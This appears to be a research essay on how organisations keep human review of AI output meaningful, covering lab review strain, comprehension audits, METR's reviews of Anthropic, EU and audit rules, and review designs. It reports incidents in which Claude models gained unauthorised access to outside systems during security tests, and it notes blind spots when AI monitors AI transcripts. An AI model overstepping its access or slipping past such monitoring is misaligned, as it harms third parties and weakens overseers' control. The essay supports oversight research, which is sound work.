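In AI laboratories, the main difficulty is the amount of work to review. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reported that by August 2026 its Claude models led 26% of its research and development work. "Led" means that Claude completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work.

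Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI will produce more work than reviewers can handle well before it produces work too difficult for people to judge, which is the problem researchers have long worried about. They quote an Anthropic employee who says that on some days "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore", and an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code. These are individual remarks, but both people work where the shift to AI-produced work has gone furthest.

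AI agents make review harder because they carry out many steps on their own and keep asking for permission. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. This is a position paper based on other people's research, and some of its evidence comes from developers' own accounts.

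Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of the strain in public AI projects, where anyone can see the reviews. Across projects from 224 organisations, they compared early 2024, before AI coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. Developers propose code changes as pull requests, which colleagues can comment on and approve.

Regular contributors submitted more code in the later period, with a median increase of 183%. The share of pull requests that received a human review stayed at about 80% where there was no sign of AI use. It was usually about eight percentage points lower where there were signs of it, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. For accounts that submitted at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, the human review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% among projects active throughout.

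The number of human comments per thousand lines fell further, to 46% of its earlier level for ordinary pull requests and 36% for those with signs of AI use. But the amount of code rose by 183%, to 2.8 times its earlier level, so at these rates the total number of comments would be about the same as before or up to 30% higher. Reviewers may be working as hard as ever but spreading their attention over more code.

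Fewer comments per line could also be harmless if AI code contains fewer small mistakes, or if developers fix them before asking a colleague to review the code. Public projects may also differ from the laboratories' private ones. Still, the figures do show that a steady review rate can hide a large fall in attention. A bank that reports "100% human review" of its supplier drafts could have the same problem.

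### Explaining the work without AI

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which an independent auditor tests whether people understand the work they have approved. The auditor chooses a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how the laboratory trains a model, and studies it before telling the team. The team then attends a meeting much like an oral exam, at short notice. Team members may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.

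At least one person must be able to explain each important aspect, including how the system works, why the team built it that way and what the results were. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because the field does not yet know. If the team fails, the laboratory pauses every release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything. Teams can appeal, and managers may not punish individuals for a poor result.

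The audits would cover only a sample of the work. If a share f of all projects would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 25% of projects would fail an audit (f = 25%), 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits a modest number for one quarter. But if only 5% of projects would fail, 17 audits would still have a 58% chance of finding at least one failure. A single failure is therefore poor evidence of a widespread problem, and the laboratory would need to look at how many teams fail. On average, about four of the 17 would fail at f = 25% and fewer than one at f = 5%.

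The proposal addresses a weakness in ordinary sign-off, which is that a person can approve work without understanding it. It also gives the auditor influence, since a failed audit stops a release. But understanding is only one condition for dissent. A researcher might explain a risky experiment perfectly and still not object to it, especially if a competitor is about to release a similar model.

Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to be more careful if they know they may be audited, citing research by Mosier and colleagues on accountability. That research supports the idea only weakly, because making pilots accountable had no significant effect in the experiment.

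No laboratory has tried comprehension audits yet, so nobody knows whether auditors would agree on grades or whether teams could pass by cramming. The auditors would need deep expertise and long access to the laboratory. An auditor who depends on the laboratory for that access, or for income, has a reason to be lenient.

### A reviewer from outside the laboratory

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has begun to challenge Anthropic from outside. Anthropic's risk reports estimate how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. In its August 2026 report, the company raised its estimate for harm from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

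Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

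METR accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the reasoning behind it, which is a more useful challenge than simple agreement or disagreement. If the risk is low because the models are limited, it could rise with the next model even if Anthropic keeps every safeguard in place.

METR had made a similar objection earlier in the year in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI automating research. METR (2026) later updated the review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in the way the update anticipated. If Anthropic did, the objection led to a correction, though not necessarily to any change in how Anthropic develops its models.

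The terms of the October review limited METR's independence. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's check. However, they worked only from the company's internal report. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it would give six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

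METR had more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and say that material had been redacted. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers cannot check much of the basis for that disagreement.

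Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some laboratory staff. Gyges notes that an accountant with close personal ties to a client would generally have to step aside. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. Effective challenge requires the standing to bring about change, so by that standard these objections are serious. METR's criticisms could still be right, and an organisation too close to Anthropic to object would be unlikely to have published them.

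Anthropic also had its own AI, Claude, review the misalignment assessment, and included the review in its *Risk Report* (2026). Claude may have helped by finding errors in the argument, but a model's opinion on whether models like it are safe cannot replace an outside review.

Preparing material for an outside reviewer can expose gaps in an internal review. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts quickly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company identified these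 transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, the outside reviewer.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. People could not have read that many transcripts, so AI made a far wider search possible. But Claude was judging the conduct of other Claude models, and any kind of misconduct it failed to recognise would be missing from the results.

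## What do laws and professional standards require of the person who checks?

Several laws and professional standards require a person to check an AI system's output. Some only require the person to be present. Others require them to understand the system, to have the power to reject its output, or to be independent. Most rules on independence deal only with whether an auditor has a stake in the client, not with whether the auditor starts from an AI's answer.

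### The overseer in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets out in unusual detail what human overseers of "high-risk" systems must be able to do. These systems include those that score people's creditworthiness. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to build them so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it, stop the system and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

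According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation that uses the system must give the job of checking to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it can organise the work as it likes. Neither article sets a minimum time per case, a maximum caseload or a reporting line outside the business.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard on its own, since learning about it did not help Skitka's students notice what the machine had missed. Caseloads and deadlines probably matter more, and the bank, not the developer, controls them. A supervisor could argue that "support" includes enough time to read the file, but the article does not state this explicitly.

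The Act comes closest to requiring independent checks for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. One of them can be the person operating the system, according to a recital reproduced in *AI Act Documents*. Since both people examine the same match, they may well make the same mistake. EU or national law can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

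A separate duty on AI literacy covers every AI system, including the tool that drafted the supplier assessment. Organisations originally had to ensure that their staff were AI literate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now requires them only to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, and explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level for anyone.

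### Compliance tools outside the high-risk rules

The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. EU lawmakers said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Until the duties start, banks have no legal duty to meet Article 14.

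Many compliance tools will stay outside these rules even after 2027. Annex III, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, covers systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. The law firm William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services* notes that life and health insurance have no such exception. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, a system that only monitors a bank's existing loans for internal risk purposes, for example, falls outside the rules. The financial categories concern decisions about individuals, so an LLM that assesses a corporate supplier would apparently fall outside them too.

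Some tools are exempt from the high-risk category because a person is supposed to check them. One of the Commission's examples is a system that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits. This would normally count as high-risk, but it is exempt because it only summarises and the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. By contrast, a chatbot that answers the official's legal questions about a particular applicant is high-risk because its answers materially influence the decision.

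But a summary can influence a decision just as much. The supplier draft steered the officer by listing the certificate without its scope. If an official is supposed to read the reports but in practice reads only the summary, the duties meant to address that habit don't apply to the system. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have a section on preventing circumvention, but the developer makes the initial assessment, usually without knowing how busy the official will be.

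### Bank customers and money laundering

The European Union's new anti-money-laundering law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), will cover more compliance work when it starts to apply on 10 July 2027. Article 76(5) allows banks and other covered businesses to use AI in decisions about customers, on certain conditions. It requires "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness" of decisions about whether to accept, refuse or keep a customer, about one-off transactions, and about changes in how closely the bank checks a customer.

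The article does not define "meaningful", but it does make accuracy a purpose of the intervention. A reviewer who approves 200 decisions in an hour without opening a file can hardly ensure that they are accurate. A supervisor therefore has a better argument against such a review than under a rule that required only a person's approval.

It also matters that the article covers acceptances as well as refusals. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) had three language models process alerts for 12,200 fictional customers, 1,200 of them based on people on the UK and EU sanctions lists. A bank that passed every alert to an investigator would refer about 136 innocent customers for every 1,000 it screened, while the models referred between 0.6 and 17. But the models wrongly cleared 1.6% to 2.2% of the listed people whose names had raised an alert, while a simple rule based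 on dates of birth cleared none. These results exclude 21 customers affected by an error in the test data.

If a bank's staff looked only at the alerts that a model referred to them, they would never see the listed people it had cleared. Accepting those people as new customers solely because the model had cleared them would seem to breach Article 76(5). It is less clear whether staff could check a sample of cleared alerts or would have to look at each one. If they had to look at each one, the bank would lose much of the time it hoped to save.

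Customers can also demand an explanation and challenge the decision, which gives the bank a reason to look again. This helps people the bank wrongly refused, but it doesn't expose money launderers the bank wrongly accepted, because they won't complain.

Other parts of the regulation come closer to protecting independent challenge. When banks share information about risky customers, they may include AI-generated material only if the process had adequate human oversight. A bank that receives such information can't rely on it alone and has to assess customers' transactions itself. This should make it harder for one bank's mistake to spread to the others, though less so if they all use the same model.

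The regulation also requires businesses to protect compliance officers and other staff from retaliation for their work on reporting suspicious activity. Most rules on human oversight give a person the power to object but don't address what happens to them afterwards. However, this protection is specific to reporting suspicious activity, so it may not cover an officer who complains that the bank's AI tool is unreliable.

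### When a score is already the decision

EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. An organisation might try to avoid this rule by having an employee make the final decision. The EU Court of Justice limited that option in *C-634/21* (2023), the SCHUFA judgment.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sends lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay a loan. Although the lender then decides whether to grant the loan, the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost all consumer loan applications where the score was too low.

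The Court was worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's action counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain how it had calculated the score, and the lender generally could not. That reasoning applies less directly to a bank that runs its own model, because the bank can answer for both the score and the decision. The judgment also protects individuals, so the supplier could not invoke it.

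In SCHUFA, the Court considered how much the score influenced lenders, not how carefully their staff reviewed it. That does not establish that the law disregards a reviewer who nearly always agrees with a machine. A low override rate may only mean that the score is usually right, but after this judgment a bank with such a rate should be ready to show what its reviewers contribute.

The right to a human reviewer is also limited. Organisations may still make decisions automatically if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it or the person consents. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision, so a human may review it only after it has been made and the person has complained.

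### Auditors and bank supervisors

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of listed companies. It has issued no standard or staff guidance specifically on AI, according to the audit software company Fieldguide. CalCPA's *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1* explains that the board's recent amendments on technology cover computer-assisted analysis in general. Audit firms therefore assume that the older standards permit AI if they validate it properly. The PCAOB is researching whether it needs new guidance or standards, according to Going Concern's *The PCAOB asked big firms how they're using generative AI*.

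PCAOB leaders have described scepticism, judgement and human oversight as indispensable, according to NYSSCPA, a society of accountants. That sets an expectation but doesn't specify how much of an AI's work an auditor should repeat. Firms may learn that only when an inspector criticises them, and Fieldguide notes that board members' public remarks have already raised the concern of regulating by inspection. *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000* (Hagy, 2026) reports that a new PCAOB standard on audit firms' systems of quality control takes effect on 15 December 2026. The standard may give inspectors grounds to examine how a firm supervises AI across all its audits.

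The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) published a practice aid on AI in October 2026. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the aid covers AI use by both auditors and their clients, and warns that AI can distort evidence and judgments unless firms strengthen controls, supervision and scepticism.

General rules on audit evidence may support independent challenge more than any of these statements do. Wang explains that auditors can't rely on managers' answers without corroborating them. International proposals on audit evidence, released for comment in August 2026, restate this. An LLM that turns a finance chief's explanation into a confident paragraph adds no evidence, so the auditor still has to corroborate the explanation. A similar rule for supplier reviews would require the officer to check the certificate itself,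 however good the draft looked.

Wang also infers from the standards that an estimate should change only when someone gives a new reason, and that the file should show what changed. The UK's Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, asks people who review AI output to be sceptical and aware of automation bias. In discussions held by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, participants treated human oversight as non-negotiable. Wang points out that neither body's document considers how the AI responds when the reviewer disagrees with it. A reviewer could follow the UK guidance and question an estimate, and the model could revise it only because the reviewer questioned it.

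US bank supervisors have left more to the banks, since their April 2026 guidance sets no standard for someone who reviews an LLM's draft.

### Can a signature satisfy the rules?

The main rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Person present | Understands the system | Can refuse | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Usually two | Yes | Yes | Separate checks |
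| Anti-money-laundering regulation, customer decisions | Yes | Not stated | Implied | Not required |
| Data protection law, permitted automated decisions | Often only on request | Not stated | Implied | Not required |
| Audit standards | Yes | General duty of competence | Yes | Of the client |

None of these laws or standards requires the reviewer to form a view before seeing the AI's answer. Critics argue that an organisation can therefore comply by naming a reviewer and collecting signatures. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes teams that point to an organisation chart and assume it proves human oversight. A chart can show who is responsible, but not whether that person has time to read a file or has ever rejected one.

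Outside auditors won't necessarily notice. For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 people in Ireland and the UK whose companies use AI in their core business. Eleven said that compliance relies too much on good faith and assumptions, and two mentioned financial pressure on auditors to sign off. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, so the counts illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

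Defenders of broad rules can reply that detailed ones are just as easy to satisfy on paper. If a law required ten minutes per file, a reviewer could simply leave the file open for ten minutes. The time needed also varies, since a routine supplier takes less time to review than one that stores customer data abroad. Terms such as "competence", "authority" and "meaningful" allow a supervisor to examine what actually happens, much as the Court in SCHUFA looked past the lender's formal role.

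This reply is legally sound, but it depends on supervisors asking for more than a chart. The AI Act gives them evidence they can ask for, because organisations must keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. However, a bank that complies with existing rules on internal governance is treated as fulfilling the Act's duty to monitor the system. If bank supervisors accept a signature as proof of compliance with those rules, the AI Act may change little. Nobody knows yet how strict supervisors will be, because the high-risk duties and the anti-money-laundering regulation do not apply until 2027.

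Some critics would put less weight on the individual reviewer. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* discusses the researcher Ben Green's proposal to replace human oversight with institutional oversight. An organisation would have to justify its use of an AI system and evaluate it, then submit the decision for democratic review and approval. That process suits a public body that decides on benefits better than a bank's internal drafting tool, which a parliament is unlikely to debate. But a banking supervisor could still adopt the requirement to justify and evaluate the system, and ask for evidence that reviewers catch the tool's mistakes before the bank counts their approval as a safeguard.

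## How should an oversight function arrange its use of AI, and how can it test whether people still object?

None of the main rules specifies when a reviewer should look at the AI's answer, so each oversight function has to decide. Researchers have tested some designs, though mostly on doctors, shoppers and online workers rather than compliance officers. Other designs have only been proposed.

| Design | What it should prevent | Evidence so far |
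|---|---|---|
| Commit-first review | The draft sets the reviewer's starting point | Tested on people, mixed results |
| Evidence without a verdict | Reviewers copy the AI's conclusion | Tested on people, benefit faded with practice |
| Objections from the AI | Nobody argues against approval | Tested on people, mixed results |
| Different models for different lines | Both lines miss the same problem | Shared errors measured, arrangement untested |
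| Sign-off for each claim | One signature covers claims nobody read | Proposed |
| Changes only on new evidence | Reviewers or models give way to pressure | Proposed |
| Recorded dissent | Objections disappear from the file | Proposed |
| Sampling dismissed cases | The AI's misses stay hidden | Proposed after a test that measured the misses |

### Rating the file before opening the draft

In commit-first review, the officer records a rating and a reason before opening the AI's draft. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs of this kind in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They found that "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before they accept advice, reduced overreliance more than simply explaining the AI's recommendations did. But people tended to like and trust a system less when they performed better with it, and those who enjoy demanding thought benefited more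 than others.

A newer experiment supports reading the source material first. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people AI summaries of customer reviews for four Amazon products, either before or after some of the reviews themselves. The summaries had more influence on people who read them first, while the reviews had a similar influence in either order. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated the summaries' effect on them. A compliance officer who reads the draft before the file could similarly believe they based their decision on the file and underestimate the draft's influence. However, the stakes in the experiment were low because participants were choosing products such as bin bags for an imaginary friend.

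The results for doctors are less encouraging. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 clinicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start, and the other recorded their own answers first. The first group averaged 85% and the second 82%, compared with 75% for clinicians without AI. The gap between the two AI groups was not statistically significant overall, but the group that used AI from the start did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points.

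Committing first therefore brought no visible benefit and may have made the most important decisions worse. One likely reason is that GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the clinicians who used it, so relying on it did little harm on average. Commit-first review should help most when the AI is wrong, so a bank that tests it should count those cases separately.

The order also affected the AI. In a sample of cases where the clinician went first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% where the AI had not seen them. This happened even though the AI had been instructed to analyse the case before considering the clinician's view. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) then tested 21 variants of eight models on 61 cases in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. When the clinician's reasoning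 left out the correct diagnosis, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it, and GPT-4o was 29.8 points less likely.

A bank should therefore hide the officer's and the assistant's ratings from each other until both are complete. Otherwise the assistant may repeat the officer's view, and the officer may mistake this for an independent opinion. If the officer has to share a first impression, saying how uncertain it is helps. In three newer models, such signals recovered accuracy lost to misleading input.

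Committing first also doesn't make people stick to their judgment. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw a recommendation and then made a final forecast. They gave a company AI's recommendation a weight of about 0.65, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's. At that weight, someone who first said 40 and then saw the AI say 60 would finish at 53. In a small exploratory analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that those who were surer of their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's. Confidence is therefore worth recording next to the rating, although confident people can still be wrong.

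The record is useful even if the officer later changes it. *More Isn't Always Better* used the same three stages of judgment, advice and final decision to measure how often people switched. A bank could count how often officers changed a wrong rating to a right one, and a right one to a wrong one. Among the clinicians who committed to an answer first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's answer and fell in 12.

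Clinicians who committed to an answer first took about a minute longer per case, or 92 seconds longer excluding those who did not follow the instructions. A supplier's file takes far longer to read than a one-page case, so committing first would add much more time at a bank. A quicker version is to read only the few documents that could change the rating, then write down one rating and one reason.

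Handing a reviewer a finished draft looks like the weakest arrangement. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes an analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the work to the other. That result doesn't establish whether the person or the AI should go first.

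### Smaller jobs for the assistant

The assistant can also supply evidence and leave the conclusion to the officer. For the supplier, it would list every address on the certificate and every place where customer data will go, with the page for each, and rate nothing. In the DeepMind study, quotations without a verdict helped fact-checkers until they became better at the task, so a bank should repeat any test of this layout once its staff have experience. This layout gives the officer more work than a finished draft does, and the assistant can still mislead by leaving something out, so it should also list what it looked for and could not find.

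Asking the assistant for objections has a weaker record. Jain and colleagues showed some workers two AI arguments, one that a sentence was accurate and one that it was not. This didn't help workers when the AI's own verdict was right or hurt them when it was wrong, possibly because they ignored both arguments. Group experiments with AI objectors have had mixed results. An officer will probably get more from asking for specific facts that count against approval, with page numbers, than from asking for the best case against the supplier.

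A bank can check how readily its AI assistant tells people what they want to hear. Kekatos and colleagues propose asking a model the same ten compliance questions twice, once with instructions to act as a neutral consultant and once with instructions to advise the company favourably. If the answers differ, whoever writes the instructions can sway the assessment. They estimate that the test would take a day, but they have not run it.

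Giving internal audit a different model reduces the number of cases both models miss only if the two make different mistakes. In the sanctions-screening study, Huyut found that the three models tested did make different mistakes. One missed listed people mainly because it treated small differences in dates of birth as conflicts, contrary to the bank's policy. Another mostly treated spelling variants as different names. In 17 of its 24 misses, the third assessed the customer correctly but dismissed the alert anyway. Other research found that strong models share many errors, so a bank would have to compare the models on its own files. Internal audit must also start from the supplier's file, not the officer's summary.

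Ordinary software could catch some of these errors without a second model. It could find the third model's contradictions by comparing that model's stated assessment with its decision, at almost no cost. Huyut also suggests letting a fixed rule compare the dates and leaving only the names to the model, but nobody has tested this combination yet. For suppliers, a simple script could compare the addresses on the certificate with those on the subcontractor list every time, regardless of what is in the draft.

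### Signatures, changes of mind and recorded dissent

A single signature on a four-page draft covers perhaps thirty claims, and nobody can tell which the officer checked. With sign-off for each claim, the officer confirms separately, for example, that a supplier holds a certificate and that the certificate covers the place where the data will be held. In the scoring system of Kekatos and colleagues, a compliance tool gets the top mark for sign-off only if every copied answer needs its own approval. They also want each use of AI logged, with the user, the instructions and a digital fingerprint of the output.

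This design is untested and could easily backfire. People who have to click "confirm" thirty times may stop reading, as users of AI agents do when the agents keep asking for permission. A more sensible design would require separate signatures only on the four or five claims that could change the decision. Kekatos and colleagues suggest treating a very quick, favourable answer as a sign of rubber-stamping. That is a reasonable way to choose files for a second look, but some questions are easy, and staff who know about the measure can leave the page open without reading it.

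Supplier ratings could also follow the auditing principle that an estimate changes only when someone gives a new reason. The rule would apply to both the officer and the assistant, and the file would show the old rating, the new one and the page that justified the change. The rule has to allow for corrected reasoning as well as new documents, since someone may have good reason to change a rating after a colleague points out that they misread a clause. Someone determined to approve a supplier could still cite a trivial fact, but a later reviewer could see that it was trivial.

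If the officer still objects, the file should record who disagreed, how the business responded, who decided and why. Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that organisations should make challenge a formal procedure and log which evidence the AI showed, which it omitted and what happened when a user dissented. Otherwise, approving a polished draft is easier than reconstructing the record behind it. Niu's data concern how visible AI failures are in different countries, so they don't test whether such a log protects dissent. Staff may also write less frankly if they expect a lawyer to read the log after something goes wrong.

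A count of objections is hard to interpret. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people may stay silent because they don't know the procedure or fear the consequences. It recommends also looking at how long objections take to resolve, how many lead to a correction and whether the same problem returns. A bank might also track the share of objections that officers withdrew without new evidence, since a rise would point to pressure.

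The log is more useful if it also records what happened later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record, for each AI output, what kind of human review it had, how much AI helped with that review, and whether any defect was found during the review or only after release. A compliance team could likewise record in its log whether a supplier it approved later loses data or fails an audit, though this evidence may take years to arrive.

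### Looking at what the AI dismissed

An AI that filters alerts can wrongly close cases that nobody then sees, so Huyut recommends taking the human review sample from the dismissals.

In that study, excluding the faulty test cases, the most selective model dismissed 1,646 innocent customers and 17 people on the sanctions lists, so about 1% of its dismissals were wrong. A random sample of 100 dismissals would have a 64% chance of including at least one of these errors. But Huyut put far more listed people among the customers than a real bank would have. If only one dismissal in 10,000 were wrong, the bank would need to sample about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding an error.

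Targeted sampling takes much less work. In 11 of its 17 misses, that model judged that two names were different, so a bank using the model could review most or all of the dismissals that rested on the name alone. The bank should still review a few dismissals at random, because targeting only finds the kinds of error it already knows about.

Sampling dismissals also misses people who never triggered an alert. In Huyut's test, the name search failed to raise an alert for about 7% of listed people before any model was involved, several times as many as the models dismissed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar problem in the US food assistance programme. When people reviewed only the cases the AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors if the AI flagged every detectable error, but only 17 did if it flagged 60% of them. When people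 also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, the number fell only from 27 to 25, because those reviews could find errors the AI had missed.

### Why the override rate misleads

Many organisations could easily calculate their override rate. Deloitte's *AI Workforce Transformation* advises banks to treat a steadily falling override rate, together with sparse or formulaic records of challenge, as a possible sign of automation bias. But the rate also falls when the AI improves. It depends on three quantities:

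override rate = e·c + (1 − e)·f

Here e is the share of AI outputs that are wrong, c is the catch rate, and f is the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly override. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls overriding a wrong output "corrective" and overriding a correct one "detrimental". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance, so a low c means over-reliance and a high f means under-reliance.

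| What happened | e | c | f | Override rate | Outputs with an uncaught error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 70% | 2% | 8.8% | 3.0% |
| The AI improved | 4% | 70% | 2% | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| Reviewers became complacent | 10% | 29% | 2% | 4.7% | 7.1% |
| Reviewers overrode the wrong things | 10% | 29% | 6.6% | 8.8% | 7.1% |

The override rate is the same in the second and third rows, but complacent reviewers let through almost six times as many errors. A steady rate isn't reassuring either, because reviewers can miss more real errors while rejecting more sound work, as in the last row. A manager who set a minimum override rate might produce this result.

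In one of Deloitte's examples, overrides fall while the model's measured accuracy stays the same. This is better evidence of complacency than a fall in overrides alone, because it rules out an improvement in the AI. The comparison works only if someone measures accuracy independently of the reviewers. If the bank counts an output as correct whenever a reviewer accepts it, complacency will make the AI look more accurate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing overrides with a separately measured error rate, and states that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing at all.

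### Planting errors in the drafts

A seeded error is a mistake the bank deliberately places in the workflow, so it knows how many there were to catch. If a bank plants 50 over a year and officers catch 35, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. If they catch only 15, the interval is about 19% to 44%. With 50 seeded errors, the bank can therefore distinguish alert reviewers from very complacent ones, but it can't detect a fall from 70% to 60%, which would take roughly 350 in each period.

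The bank can then estimate how many real errors got through. Suppose officers overrode 88 of 1,000 ordinary outputs, not counting the seeded drafts, and an experienced colleague rechecks those 88 and confirms that 70 contained real errors. If the catch rate is 70%, there were about 100 errors in total, and about 30 got through. Given the uncertainty in the catch rate, the number could be anywhere from 16 to 55.

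The same calculation distinguishes the two cases with a 4.7% override rate. If the AI has improved, officers still catch about 70% of seeded errors, so their 28 correct overrides imply that the AI made 40 errors and 12 got through. If officers have become complacent, they catch about 29% of seeded errors, so their 29 correct overrides imply that the AI made 100 errors and 71 got through.

Other industries already use such tests. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, describe how the US airport security agency inserts fake weapons into screeners' X-ray images, and how clinical laboratories must process samples whose known results are withheld from them. They propose giving people at AI companies deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents and measuring how many they reject. AI companies have allowed this kind of test on their automated monitors,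 but nobody has published a test of the people behind those monitors.

The result depends heavily on which errors the bank plants. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, put wrong figures into financial briefs and had an AI model check them. The model corrected 89% of figures taken from another company, which left a visible duplicate in the brief, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds of error. The reviewer was an AI model, but people also catch slips more easily than misapplied rules. A bank should therefore copy its seeded errors from real past failures, in roughly the proportions that occurred, and report the catch rate for each kind.

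Omissions need special care because they are the hardest errors to spot in a draft. One realistic way to seed an omission is to take a draft that correctly warned about a supplier and delete the warning. The bank should also have an expert confirm that each seeded error is a real error. The 21 faulty cases in Huyut's test data were discovered only because a simple rule that should have missed nobody appeared to miss some of them.

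Even realistic seeded errors will probably make reviewers look better than they are. Pistillo and colleagues note that people behave differently when they suspect a test. Lijo cites research showing that people often miss rare items in a visual search, and planting errors makes errors less rare. The added errors also give reviewers practice, which is partly why *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends seeded faults. To test whether staff could still manage without the assistant, a bank can have them review a few old files unaided each quarter.

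Staff may see the planted errors as a trap. The bank should tell them in advance that it plants errors and why, without saying when, and show them each result soon afterwards. It should report results by team and not hold a single miss against anyone. A reviewer who fears punishment can easily protect themselves by rejecting everything doubtful, which would raise f along with the catch rate. Rechecking the overrides would reveal this.

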